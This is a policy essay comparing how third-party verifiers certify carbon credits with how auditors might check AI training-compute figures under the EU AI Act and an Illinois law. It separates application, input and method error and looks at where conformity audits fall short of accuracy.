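# Procedural conformity and ground truth in third-party verification: carbon credits and AI compute

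## What a verifier certifies, and three ways a certified number can be wrong

In third-party verification, an outside firm, the verifier, checks a claim so that people who had no part in making it can rely on it. Investors depend on verification for company accounts, and regulators for factory emissions. When the claim is a number, a verifier can certify either that the claimant reached it by an approved method or that it is true. The difference hardly matters if the method is good, but if the method gives wrong answers, a number can pass every check of the procedure and still be far from the truth.

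Carbon credits and AI training compute both raise this problem. Commercial verifiers have certified carbon credits, each representing a tonne of greenhouse gas, since the 2000s, so there is a long record to study. Lawmakers have only recently begun to impose legal duties based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build an AI model, and somebody will have to check the figures that developers declare.

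### How a carbon credit comes about

A carbon credit is a tradeable unit for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies typically buy credits to offset their own emissions. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets a quality threshold for credits, describes how to calculate the number of credits in its *Core Carbon Principles* (2024). The calculation subtracts the emissions that occurred with the project in place from the emissions in a baseline scenario, then adjusts for leakage, meaning emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers shut out of one forest move to the next.

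The baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without the project. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a critical study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., describes it as a counterfactual that no one can directly observe or verify.

The largest crediting programme is the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), run by Verra, a non-profit in Washington; by Ostfeld's account, Verra-certified projects supplied 64% of all the credits that buyers retired in 2024. A credit under its rules comes about roughly like this:

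1. The project developer picks an approved methodology. In Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) this is a set of criteria and procedures for drawing the project's boundary, determining the baseline, showing that the project needed carbon revenue to happen, calculating the reductions and monitoring them. Verra approves a methodology once, and many projects can then use it.
2. The developer applies the methodology to the site and obtains a baseline. For a forest project this might mean taking the past rate of clearing in a comparable region and projecting it forward.
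3. A verifier validates the plan, which means judging in advance whether it conforms to the rules and whether the assumptions behind the forecast are reasonable. The developer hires and pays this firm, an arrangement that Ostfeld counts among the market's conflicts of interest.
4. The developer runs the project, collects the data that the methodology calls for, and writes a monitoring report with the reductions claimed for the period.
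5. A verifier, sometimes the same firm, verifies that report after the fact, working from historical data.
6. The developer submits the documents and Verra issues one unit per verified tonne. Before doing so Verra checks that the file is complete and may add what Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025) calls an "accuracy review", although the stated purpose of that review is to assess conformance to the programme's rules.

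### What training compute is, and why laws set thresholds in it

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it data while computers repeatedly adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves) until its output improves. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A single addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train the model.

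Legislators who want stricter duties for the most capable AI models cannot easily measure capability, and before training there is no model to test. Developers can, however, forecast training compute before a run starts, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the European Commission's research centre, therefore treats training compute as a proxy for capability. It discusses having developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a run, before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and its developer takes on extra duties. The proxy becomes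 less accurate over time because better training methods get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so the report proposes regular reviews of the threshold.

The declared figure is usually an estimate. Erben and colleagues describe a hardware-based estimate, which starts from the chips and how long they ran, and an architecture-based estimate, which starts from the model's parameters. Both require someone to decide first which operations count. Engineers often have chips repeat calculations during training to save memory, and this practice, known as recomputation, adds operations without adding training. Until a rule specifies whether the repeats count, an auditor has no true figure to check the declared one against.

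A carbon credit seller earns more with every extra tonne certified. An AI developer who wants to stay outside the law's scope benefits instead from a compute figure that is too low, and only if the error keeps the model below the legal threshold.

### Conformity and accuracy, materiality and assurance

A conformity audit checks whether the claimant followed the prescribed procedure, while an accuracy audit checks whether the reported quantity is within a stated margin of the true quantity, or ground truth.

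There are good reasons to prefer conformity audits. Two verifiers with the same file and the same rulebook should reach the same answer, and neither has to determine how much forest would have been lost without each project. Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025) lists consistency among the programme's principles largely because people can compare outcomes across projects and over time if everyone applies the same methodology in the same way. An accuracy audit needs evidence from outside the rulebook to check the number against, which costs money and adds little if the methodology is sound.

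The vocabulary of verification tends to blur procedural conformity and ground truth. Under the VCS Standard, verification establishes whether a claim is "materially correct" as well as whether it conforms to requirements, but its stated objective is to assess conformance to the programme's rules and the methodology. "Correct" therefore most naturally means correct by the methodology, though buyers may hear something broader. In ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), participants in a working group on carbon verifiers observed that people sometimes think verifiers judge a credit's overall quality, when their job is mainly limited to assessing conformity with specified criteria. The ICVCM does not adopt the participants' collated views as its own, but the group included verifiers and the bodies that accredit them, who are in a position to know what the job involves.

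Materiality is the size of error above which a verifier may not give a clean opinion. Every audit needs such an allowance because no long report is free of small mistakes. Verra's definitions treat errors as material if they could influence decisions based on the statement. The VCS Standard sets the threshold at 1% of total reported reductions for projects above 300,000 tonnes a year and 5% for all others, with errors, omissions and misrepresentations added together.

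A flat percentage tolerance makes sense for carbon credits, which people buy by the tonne, but it suits a compute threshold poorly. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a 5% understatement doesn't matter for a model declared at 10^24, but it means a model declared at 9.8 × 10^24 is actually over the threshold. If materiality depends on whether an error could change a decision, the tolerable error in a compute figure depends on how close the figure is to the threshold.

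Assurance is the confidence an auditor states in an opinion, usually at one of two levels. In the glossary of the *2009 Auditing Handbook* (2009), an auditor giving reasonable assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and words the conclusion positively ("in our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects"). With limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively ("nothing has come to our attention that suggests otherwise"). Verra requires reasonable assurance for verification. The same phrase carries different expectations in a financial audit, and ICVCM's report describes confusion between the two uses. It notes that carbon verification follows its own standards and does not meet financial audit standards, and that the major audit firms remain cautious about giving reasonable assurance over carbon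 credits at all.

Materiality and assurance both describe the difference between a claim and whatever the verifier compares it with. A verifier can have reasonable assurance that a claim is within 1% of what the methodology yields and have no opinion on how far that result is from the truth.

### Application error, input error and method error

It helps to write the total error as a sum. Let R be the reported figure and T the truth. Let f be the method, x′ the inputs that the claimant reported, and x the true values of those inputs. Then f(x′) is what the method gives on the reported inputs, f(x) is what it gives on true ones, and

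R − T = [R − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − T]

The two middle quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers. Each bracket represents a different kind of error, and a different audit step finds each one.

- R − f(x′) is application error. The claimant carried out the method wrongly, for instance by skipping a deduction or mixing up units. Recalculation finds it: the verifier runs the method again on the reported inputs and compares.
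- f(x′) − f(x) is input error. The arithmetic is right, but a meter was out of calibration, or someone invented the survey responses. Recalculation cannot find this, since the same bad inputs go in again. The verifier has to test the evidence, which means tracing inputs back to instrument logs, satellite images or invoices and visiting the site.
- f(x) − T is method error. The inputs are true, the arithmetic is right, and the answer is still wrong, because the formula leaves something out or rests on a false assumption. Finding it takes a reference measurement, an independent measurement of the quantity itself that deserves more trust than the reported figure.

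Methodologies often leave the claimant some choice, such as which comparison region to use, which makes it harder to separate inputs from method. A choice the methodology permits is part of f. If the claimant picks the most generous permitted option, the resulting overstatement is method error, and a verifier who checks only whether the rules allow the choice will pass it.

The bracketed terms can also be positive or negative, so errors can offset each other. If a claim has an input error of +10,000 tonnes and a method error of −10,000 tonnes, its total is right by accident, and a verifier who corrects only the inputs leaves it off by 10,000 tonnes.

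### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer protects a forest for one year and claims 100,000 tonnes of avoided emissions. The methodology projects the past rate of clearing forward and puts baseline emissions at 150,000 tonnes. But the pressure on this forest had eased, and emissions without the project would have been 72,000 tonnes. The developer has also made two ordinary mistakes. The monitoring missed a small patch of clearing that emitted 1,500 tonnes, and a spreadsheet error made the leakage deduction 500 tonnes too small.

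| Tonnes | Baseline | Project emissions | Leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, R | 150,000 | 38,500 | 11,500 | 100,000 |
| Method on reported inputs, f(x′) | 150,000 | 38,500 | 12,000 | 99,500 |
| Method on true inputs, f(x) | 150,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 98,000 |
| Truth, T | 72,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

The application error is 500 tonnes, the input error is 1,500 and the method error is 78,000. A verifier who does everything well recalculates the spreadsheet, checks the satellite images and finds the application and input errors, which total 2,000 tonnes, or 2% of the reported figure. The 5% limit applies because the project is below 300,000 tonnes a year, so the claim can pass uncorrected even though it is five times the true figure.

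Stricter auditing of the same kind would not help much. If the limit were 1%, or the verifier insisted on correcting every error regardless of size, the claim would fall to 98,000 tonnes, which is still 4.9 times the true figure. A higher level of assurance would make the verifier more confident in the 98,000 but would not remove the 78,000-tonne overstatement. The verifier was not negligent, since the past rate of clearing was accurate and the developer used it as the methodology required.

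ICVCM's report makes a similar distinction about blame. Its participants want programmes to hold verifiers proportionately responsible for severe over-issuance, but only if the cause lies outside the methodology's prescribed calculation methods. On that view, verifiers are responsible for application and input errors, and whoever wrote and approved the methodology is responsible for method errors.

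### When an auditor can test for method error

An auditor can test for method error only where the true quantity can be observed or estimated independently of the method. A reference measurement gives the total gap, R − T. To find how much of that gap is method error, the auditor must also recalculate the number and test the evidence, then subtract the errors those checks find.

The reference need not be very precise. In the invented example, an independent estimate of 20,000 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 30% either way, would be too rough to find the 2% mistakes but easily precise enough to show that the claim is wrong. The reference does have to be independent, because if it uses the methodology's assumption about past clearing, the two figures will agree and both will be wrong.

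The true value is much easier to find in some cases than in others. For gas leaving a smokestack, a second instrument can sample the same gas at the same moment. No instrument can measure a forest baseline, but researchers can estimate it from similar forests that had no project, which requires new assumptions about what counts as similar. A training run took place on particular chips, so a true count exists once the rule has defined it, and the difficulty is getting access to the records. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing results from different measurement approaches, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Some of these ideas address undeclared runs, which the equation leaves out because they have no R to check. Where nobody can observe the quantity or estimate it independently, the size of the method error stays unknown, and a clean audit result covers only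 application error and input error.

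## What carbon crediting rules ask verifiers to check

A carbon verifier usually works under two layers of rules. ISO 14064-3, an international standard, covers the verification of any greenhouse gas statement, and each crediting programme adds its own requirements. The most relevant programmes here are Verra's VCS and the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The detailed provisions of these rules mostly describe a narrower job than checking whether the claimed reductions happened. All the rules do refer to accuracy, though, and someone who read only the definitions could reasonably conclude that verifiers make that check.

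### ISO 14064-3

The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2022) reprints the 2019 edition of ISO 14064-3 as a draft national standard. The standard requires a verifier to reach a conclusion about both a statement's accuracy and its conformity with criteria, apparently in one engagement.

The criteria are the policies, procedures or requirements the verifier compares the statement with. The verifier and client agree on them at the outset, taking into account the programme the claimant has joined. For a VCS project, they therefore include Verra's rules and the chosen methodology.

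At the end, the verifier signs an opinion that names the statement, the criteria and the level of assurance. To issue a clean ("unmodified") opinion, the verifier must have sufficient evidence, find that the claimant applied the criteria appropriately, and evaluate the claimant's internal controls if the audit relies on them. None of these conditions requires the verifier to test the criteria themselves. If the claimant misapplied the criteria to a material share of the emissions, the verifier issues an adverse opinion.

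The client has some say over how demanding the audit is, because it agrees on the level of assurance with the verifier before work starts. The verifier cannot change that level later without ending the engagement and beginning another. The intended users, who will rely on the statement, set the materiality threshold, or the verifier sets it if they have not. The examples of quantitative errors in ISO 14064-3 include incomplete inventories, misclassified emissions and misapplied calculations, which are mostly application and input errors.

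The verifier must also assess whether the proposed criteria, including the quantification methods, are suitable. If an estimate materially affects the total, the verifier must evaluate whether the estimation method is appropriate and develop an independent estimate or range to compare with the claimant's.

A verifier who took that second duty seriously could find method error, as long as the estimate did not reuse the methodology's own assumptions, such as the past rate of clearing in the invented forest example. The clause does not specify which kind of evidence to use.

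Most of the argument about a forest project's baseline takes place at validation, before verification. The validator must assess whether the baseline is the most appropriate and plausible hypothetical scenario, and the first listed step is to determine whether the intended user recognises it. The validator must also assess whether the quantification method is acceptably accurate, conservative and acceptable to the intended user. Programme administrators count as intended users, so if the programme has approved the methodology, it has in effect already decided much of what the validator must assess.

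ISO 14064-3 also covers facts that emerge after the verifier issues an opinion. If new information could materially affect the opinion, the verifier must act on it, which includes informing the claimant, the client and the programme. The verifier may also warn others that it is no longer safe to rely on the opinion. It is unclear whether a later study showing that a methodology overstates reductions would count as such information. It would affect an opinion about the tonnes reduced, but not an opinion that the claimant had followed the methodology.

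### The Verified Carbon Standard

Verra's VCS Standard is built on the ISO standards, and its wording, like theirs, covers both actual reductions and conformity with rules. Oeko-Institut (2022), a German research institute that scores crediting programmes, quotes the 2021 edition's definition of verification as an independent assessment of the reductions that "have occurred as a result of the project". This is a strong causal claim, but the definition also requires the verifier to follow the programme's rules when making the assessment. In the current edition, Verra issues credits for reductions verified "in accordance with VCS Program rules". Verra explains on its website that a verifier confirms that the project achieved the outcomes in its documents and quantified them as the relevant standard requires.

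The current edition is version 5, from December 2025. According to Verra, most of the changes that affect how developers design or run projects take effect on 1 January 2027.

Verifiers do have real accuracy work under these rules. One of the programme's principles is that claims be "accurate and conservative", and Verra gives examples of what a verifier should object to:

- a default factor from the scientific literature that is not valid for the project's climate zone
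- national averages where project data exist, unless the developer shows that the averages are accurate and conservative
- a value from the generous part of a measurement's uncertainty range

This principle gives a verifier a basis for challenging some choices that a methodology leaves open. A permitted but generous choice counts as method error, so the verifier can challenge some method error.

Verifiers cannot directly check the baseline or additionality. Additionality means that the project would not have happened without carbon revenue. The developer determines the baseline according to the methodology's requirements and, with some exceptions, demonstrates additionality the same way. The developer must also choose assumptions that help prevent overestimation. But a developer who applies the prescribed formula has conformed even if the formula sets the baseline too high.

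In the 2021 edition, a verifier gave a negative conclusion when a project did not meet the criteria, and the project could not register until the developer had taken corrective action and the same verifier had signed a positive conclusion. This rule does not block a project that meets the criteria of a biased methodology. *Not all Carbon Credits are Created Equal* (2025), a report by the accounting bodies CPA Canada and IFAC and the Institute for Sustainable Finance, a Canadian research centre, draws on interviews with market participants to describe three outcomes in practice when a verifier finds a discrepancy. Sometimes the developer corrects it. If the developer refuses, the verifier issues a negative letter and the project stops. In the third case, the developer justifies the approach by showing that it fits the methodology.

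A verifier who still doubts the formula can ask Verra, which considers verifiers' requests to clarify its rules. Refusing to sign would be harder to defend. Verra can warn, suspend or drop verifiers whose work does not conform to the programme's rules, and its verifier list shows four firms suspended from March 2025. Verifiers therefore have an incentive to follow an approved methodology even when it is bad, because departing from it risks a finding of non-conformance and following it does not.

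Materiality doesn't help either, because Verra's limits apply to errors in the claimant's report. Another registry, ICR, excludes measurement uncertainty and changes to the applied methodology from materiality.

### The Clean Development Mechanism

The CDM, which has issued credits to projects in developing countries under the Kyoto Protocol, has the boldest wording of the three. Under the *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism*, which governments adopted in 2005, the verifier (called a "designated operational entity") certifies in writing that a project achieved the verified reductions over a stated period. To do so, it determines the reductions that would not have occurred without the project, which is what a buyer cares about.

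Under the same clause, the firm must determine them using calculations consistent with the project's registered design document and monitoring plan, which rest on a methodology that the CDM's Executive Board has approved. The firm can recommend changes to the monitoring methodology for a future crediting period, but it uses the existing one for the period under review.

Governments set the materiality limits in 2011, on a scale from 0.5% of the reductions for the largest projects to 10% for the smallest. The CDM also has a form of liability that the voluntary market has mostly lacked. If the Board suspends a firm or withdraws its accreditation, and a review finds that significant deficiencies in its reports led to excess credits, the firm must acquire and cancel an equal number of tonnes. A firm that correctly applied a poor methodology is not liable, because the deficiency must be in its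 own report.

### How the methodology becomes the yardstick for accuracy

These texts do require accuracy, but a chain of definitions narrows what that means. Under ISO 14064-3, for example, a validator has to assess whether an activity is "real, quantifiable, verifiable, permanent and enforceable", and a claimant's internal controls are meant to help keep the statement free of material misstatements. A misstatement is an error, omission or misrepresentation in the claimant's statement. The verifier checks for errors by comparing the statement with the criteria, which include the methodology. A figure that follows from the methodology and sound data therefore contains no error.

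One argument for this arrangement is consistency between verifiers. Another is that financial auditors also judge company accounts against accounting rules. The comparison is limited because financial accounting has widely accepted standards, while each crediting programme sets its own standard for additionality. According to CPA Canada, IFAC and the Institute for Sustainable Finance, at least one of the four largest accounting firms stopped assessing additionality because it lacks widely accepted standards.

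Outside assessors have also graded auditing by conformity. One of Oeko-Institut's indicators for "robust third-party auditing" is whether a programme requires verifiers to assess a project's adherence to all of the programme's provisions, and Verra's programme earned full points on it. Oeko-Institut sensibly assesses quantification methodologies separately, but a programme can therefore score well on auditing even if its methodologies overstate reductions.

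### The ICVCM's 2026 study of verifiers

The ICVCM's July 2026 report is the fullest recent account of how market insiders understand the verifier's job. It comes from a working group of 19 organisations, including Verra, several verifiers and the association that represents them, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB). The group sees a "disconnect" between the verifier's formal role, "mainly limited to assessing conformity", and what the market and the public expect from third-party assurance.

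The group recommends defining the boundaries of the verifier's role more clearly and explaining the role better to the market. Most of these boundaries concern legal matters such as human rights and money laundering. The group wants verifiers to flag suspected wrongdoing outside their audit scope, and recommends guidance on when and how to do so. It did not propose a similar channel for verifiers who suspect that a methodology is biased.

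Its proposal on liability is more relevant to accuracy. Programmes would respond to verifiers' mistakes in tiers, from corrective action plans for small errors to suspension for major ones. For severe over-issuance, verifiers could have to make restitution, restate their conclusions or redo audit work, unless the methodology's own calculation methods caused the over-issuance.

The participants had two reasons for the exclusion. They considered it essential to separate discrepancies caused by a methodology's limitations from those caused by a verifier's poor work, because the two call for different responses. They also worried about driving firms out of a small profession. An ICVCM review in 2025 counted about 80 verifiers across 14 programmes, and on large projects the potential liability may be out of proportion to the fee. The exclusion is fair to verifiers, who did not choose the formula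 and cannot change it.

Because of this exclusion, the group's recommendations make no one responsible for method error, and the proposed monitoring would not detect it. The report suggests that programmes track large discrepancies between the credits in a verifier's request and the credits the programme finds eligible on review. If the programme's reviewers apply the same methodology, they will find the verifier's mistakes but repeat any errors in the methodology. Accreditation does not catch these errors either, since it assesses a verifier's systems and competence, not project outcomes.

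### Verifiers and registries describe the job differently

In July 2025 *Science* published "Auditors can't save carbon offsets", an editorial by Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Drawing on a study of 95 over-credited projects, they argued that auditors whom developers select and pay cannot guarantee the integrity of credits. Verra and the IAVVB both objected. *Caveat emptor*, an article in REDD-Monitor, a newsletter critical of offsetting, quotes from the objections and reprints Giles and Coglianese's replies.

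The IAVVB replied that Giles and Coglianese had misunderstood the verifier's function. Verifiers assess whether projects conform to methodologies and registry rules, and issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator". On this view, a firm with no power over the formula cannot be held responsible for its results.

Giles and Coglianese compare this with what others in the market have told buyers. They quote Verra as claiming that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real", and principal architects of the market as calling auditors' work "independent confirmation" that a project achieves its claimed reductions. These quotations come from critics, but they are similar to Verra's own explanation that verifiers confirm that projects achieved their outcomes. In its response, Verra defended its system as rigorous, pointed to new methodologies, and argued that the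 research behind the editorial had worked backward from a predetermined conclusion.

The registries' phrase "independent confirmation" is a reasonable description of how verifiers check some of the quantities that go into a credit, such as the trees now standing. One developer told CPA Canada, IFAC and the Institute for Sustainable Finance that verifiers want all the records and remeasure the forest plots themselves. The phrase is much less reasonable for the baseline, because there is nothing to visit. A credit is the difference between the two quantities, so confirming the trees now standing does not confirm the credit.

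The IAVVB's account of the role fits the texts better, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Giles and Coglianese blame conflicts of interest and a largely unconscious tendency to read evidence in the client's favour. They say their point doesn't depend on whether the over-crediting came from crime, mistakes or unwarranted assumptions, but the cause matters a lot for choosing a remedy. Changing who pays the auditor would achieve little if the excess comes from a prescribed formula, because an auditor with no conflict of interest would have certified the same number. Payment does matter if the excess comes from judgements that the methodology leaves open, since a biased auditor will accept generous ones. Giles and Coglianese expect better methodologies to help without eliminating such judgements, which seems right for baselines. According to their reply, the IAVVB acknowledges "subjective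 bias" in auditors' work and says the practical obstacles to addressing it are unresolved.

### Who answers for the methodology

Responsibility for method error falls, if anywhere, on the process that approves methodologies. In the VCS, a verifier first assesses a proposed methodology and confirms, in Verra's description, that it conforms with programme requirements and with best practice in the sector. Verra then decides whether to approve it. The verifier's job at this stage includes examining the formula, but the firm is again comparing a document with a rulebook. Under the 2019 programme guide, which Oeko-Institut quotes, Verra did not develop methodologies itself, so different parties wrote, assessed and approved them.

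It makes sense to deal with method error when a methodology is approved, because one methodology can serve many projects. Testing it once against good reference measurements costs far less than having every verifier do so, and the approver can change the formula. The ICVCM, which assesses whole categories of credits for its quality label, has shown that a review at this level can find problems that project audits do not look for. CPA Canada, IFAC and the Institute for Sustainable Finance report that in August 2024 the ICVCM announced that existing renewable energy methodologies did not meet its additionality requirements. These methodologies covered almost a third of the voluntary market. The immediate consequence was that credits under them could not carry the label.

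Approval also has weaknesses as a safeguard. Approvers assess a formula before they can see how it performs across many projects. The programme has a stake in the outcome because its fees depend partly on the number of credits claimed, and Giles and Coglianese criticise Verra on this point. Corrections tend not to apply retroactively. Version 5 of Verra's programme requires more frequent baseline reassessments and updates to the latest methodology versions, which should limit how long a bad formula stays in use.

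The ICVCM's assessment framework requires programmes to have procedures for addressing erroneous issuance, which is the closest thing to a remedy for credits already issued. If "erroneous" means contrary to the programme's rules, those procedures do not cover a credit that a verifier correctly certified under an approved but biased methodology.

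## What AI laws and guidelines ask auditors to check

Under recent AI rules, outside auditors mostly check whether a developer has safety procedures and follows them, whereas a carbon verifier checks a number. Training compute determines which developers the rules cover. An Illinois law of July 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, to check safety controls rather than compute.

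None of these texts requires anyone outside the company to check how many operations a training run performed. The EU comes closest, because it has an accuracy standard for the figure and a regulator that can demand evidence. But the company judges whether its own figure meets the standard.

### Which operations the EU counts

The AI Act describes only briefly what belongs in the 10^25 count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the practical detail. They do not bind providers (the Act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the market), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

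The provider should add up all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list of what counts infeasible because training techniques change quickly, so it gives examples and warns that the exclusions may change.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
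| Generating synthetic data (training examples that a model produces) that the public cannot access, including examples the developer then discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one | No |
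| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

This list defines the true figure for an auditor to test against, but the definition is hard to apply where it depends on what the operations were for. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the selection needed all of them. If the developer runs an experiment in generating synthetic data, decides that it failed and throws the results away, that compute doesn't count. The chips may do identical work in both cases, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart from the chips' logs. The auditor would need project records,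 and would sometimes have to judge whether a discarded batch was part of a selection or a failed experiment.

Distillation raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its private outputs. The compute for generating those outputs counts towards the small model's total, but the 3 × 10^25 FLOP does not. It would count if the developer had instead started the small model from the large one's parameters, so an auditor would have to establish that the developer really used distillation.

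### The 30% rule

Providers may estimate the figure by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their "best judgement", "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission describes hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, both of which can miss or miscount operations. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and the associated uncertainties.

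The accuracy part of this rule is stronger than anything in the carbon rules. Verra's materiality limits ignore method error, whereas the EU has no approved methodology that could become the standard for accuracy. The EU's margin covers the "overall" error, which should include application, input and method error. A provider who knows that a formula misses half the relevant operations therefore cannot defend the result by saying the arithmetic was correct.

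But the words "best judgement" make the standard depend on what the provider believes. A provider who sincerely believes that an estimate is within 30% has done what the guidelines ask, even if it turns out to be 60% off. An auditor applying this text would look for an estimate, a written method and assumptions that a reasonable engineer could hold. The auditor could also test the belief, for example by looking for a higher figure in the company's internal records, but none of these checks would establish that the estimate is right.

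The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one. If R is the reported figure and T the true figure, the rule accepts any T between 0.7R and 1.3R. A provider can therefore understate the true figure by up to 23% (R = T/1.3) or overstate it by up to 43% (R = T/0.7). This makes the rule somewhat stricter about understatement, which could help a developer stay below the threshold.

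Even so, a 30% margin means that a provider's estimate can fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold when its true compute is above it. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, could have used 1.17 × 10^25. The same is possible for any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to the threshold.

The guidelines only partly address this band. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, and a model with an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 and a 30% uncertainty might well qualify. But the guidelines more specifically instruct providers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold. If it falls short, the provider should closely monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total reaches 10^25. The compute annex contains no instruction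 to err on the high side, whereas Verra requires claims to be conservative as well as accurate.

The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. That is fair for the first estimate, which providers are supposed to make before the main run starts, when nobody knows exactly how long it will take or how efficiently the chips will work. But the same 30% applies after the run, when the provider has logs and could presumably make a much more accurate estimate.

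### Who can test the EU figure

A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider estimated it. Under the 30% rule, the actual compute in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This uncertainty rarely affects the legal result, since the whole range is above the threshold. It could matter if the provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties, because the Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

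Errors are more worrying in figures that providers don't report. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may never see the number. To find a mistake in it, the Commission would have to investigate, perhaps after a complaint from a company that builds on the model or an alert from its scientific panel.

According to the guidelines, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. The Commission can now request information, evaluate models, request changes (up to recalling a model from the market) and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Information requests are probably the most useful power for checking compute, because the AI Office could request chip logs, cloud invoices or the documented assumptions.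 Evaluating the finished model would reveal a lot about its capabilities but little about how many operations went into it.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the company. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so staying quiet does not lawfully delay them. This gives providers a reason to count compute carefully.

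The Commission may use all of these powers, but the guidelines do not commit the AI Office to recalculating any compute figure or require an outside auditor for one. The planned approach is "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", with informal cooperation during training. If a provider signs an approved code of practice, the Commission will focus on whether the provider follows it. The codes cover documentation, copyright and risk management, while the duty to notify is in a different article of the Act. Routine supervision may therefore consist mostly of checking conformity with a code that does not cover the compute count. Providers that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

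### What an Illinois auditor would sign

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), its annual audit has "no analog" in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, so neither of those laws requires an outside auditor's sign-off. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, finds the three laws very similar apart from the audit provisions.

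The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. From the same date, these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

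The developer must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is Section 10, which covers the framework and related publications. The auditor's report must include:

- a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
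- a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, with the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

This is mainly a conformity audit. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", or specify whether auditors must give reasonable or limited assurance. It requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is also the name of the rules for auditing company accounts, which contain no criteria for judging a plan to prevent a biological attack.

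An AI developer in Illinois writes the framework it is audited against, which makes that standard weaker than an approved carbon methodology in one important respect. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations and its cybersecurity, but the Act sets no minimum level for most of them. A company could therefore follow a weak framework fully and receive a clean report. Breaking its own framework can cost the company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so it has some incentive to promise little.

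Other provisions have the opposite effect. The company must publish the framework, so outsiders can criticise it, and must justify any material change within 30 days. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which may require more than comparing documents.

Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section should therefore assess whether those statements are true. This is the closest the audit clause comes to requiring a check on accuracy. The Act exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This standard is stricter than the EU's "best judgement" because a sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough.

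The Act's independence rules are stricter in some ways than typical practice in carbon markets. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in those markets.

### Where the Illinois compute count sits

Section 5 defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

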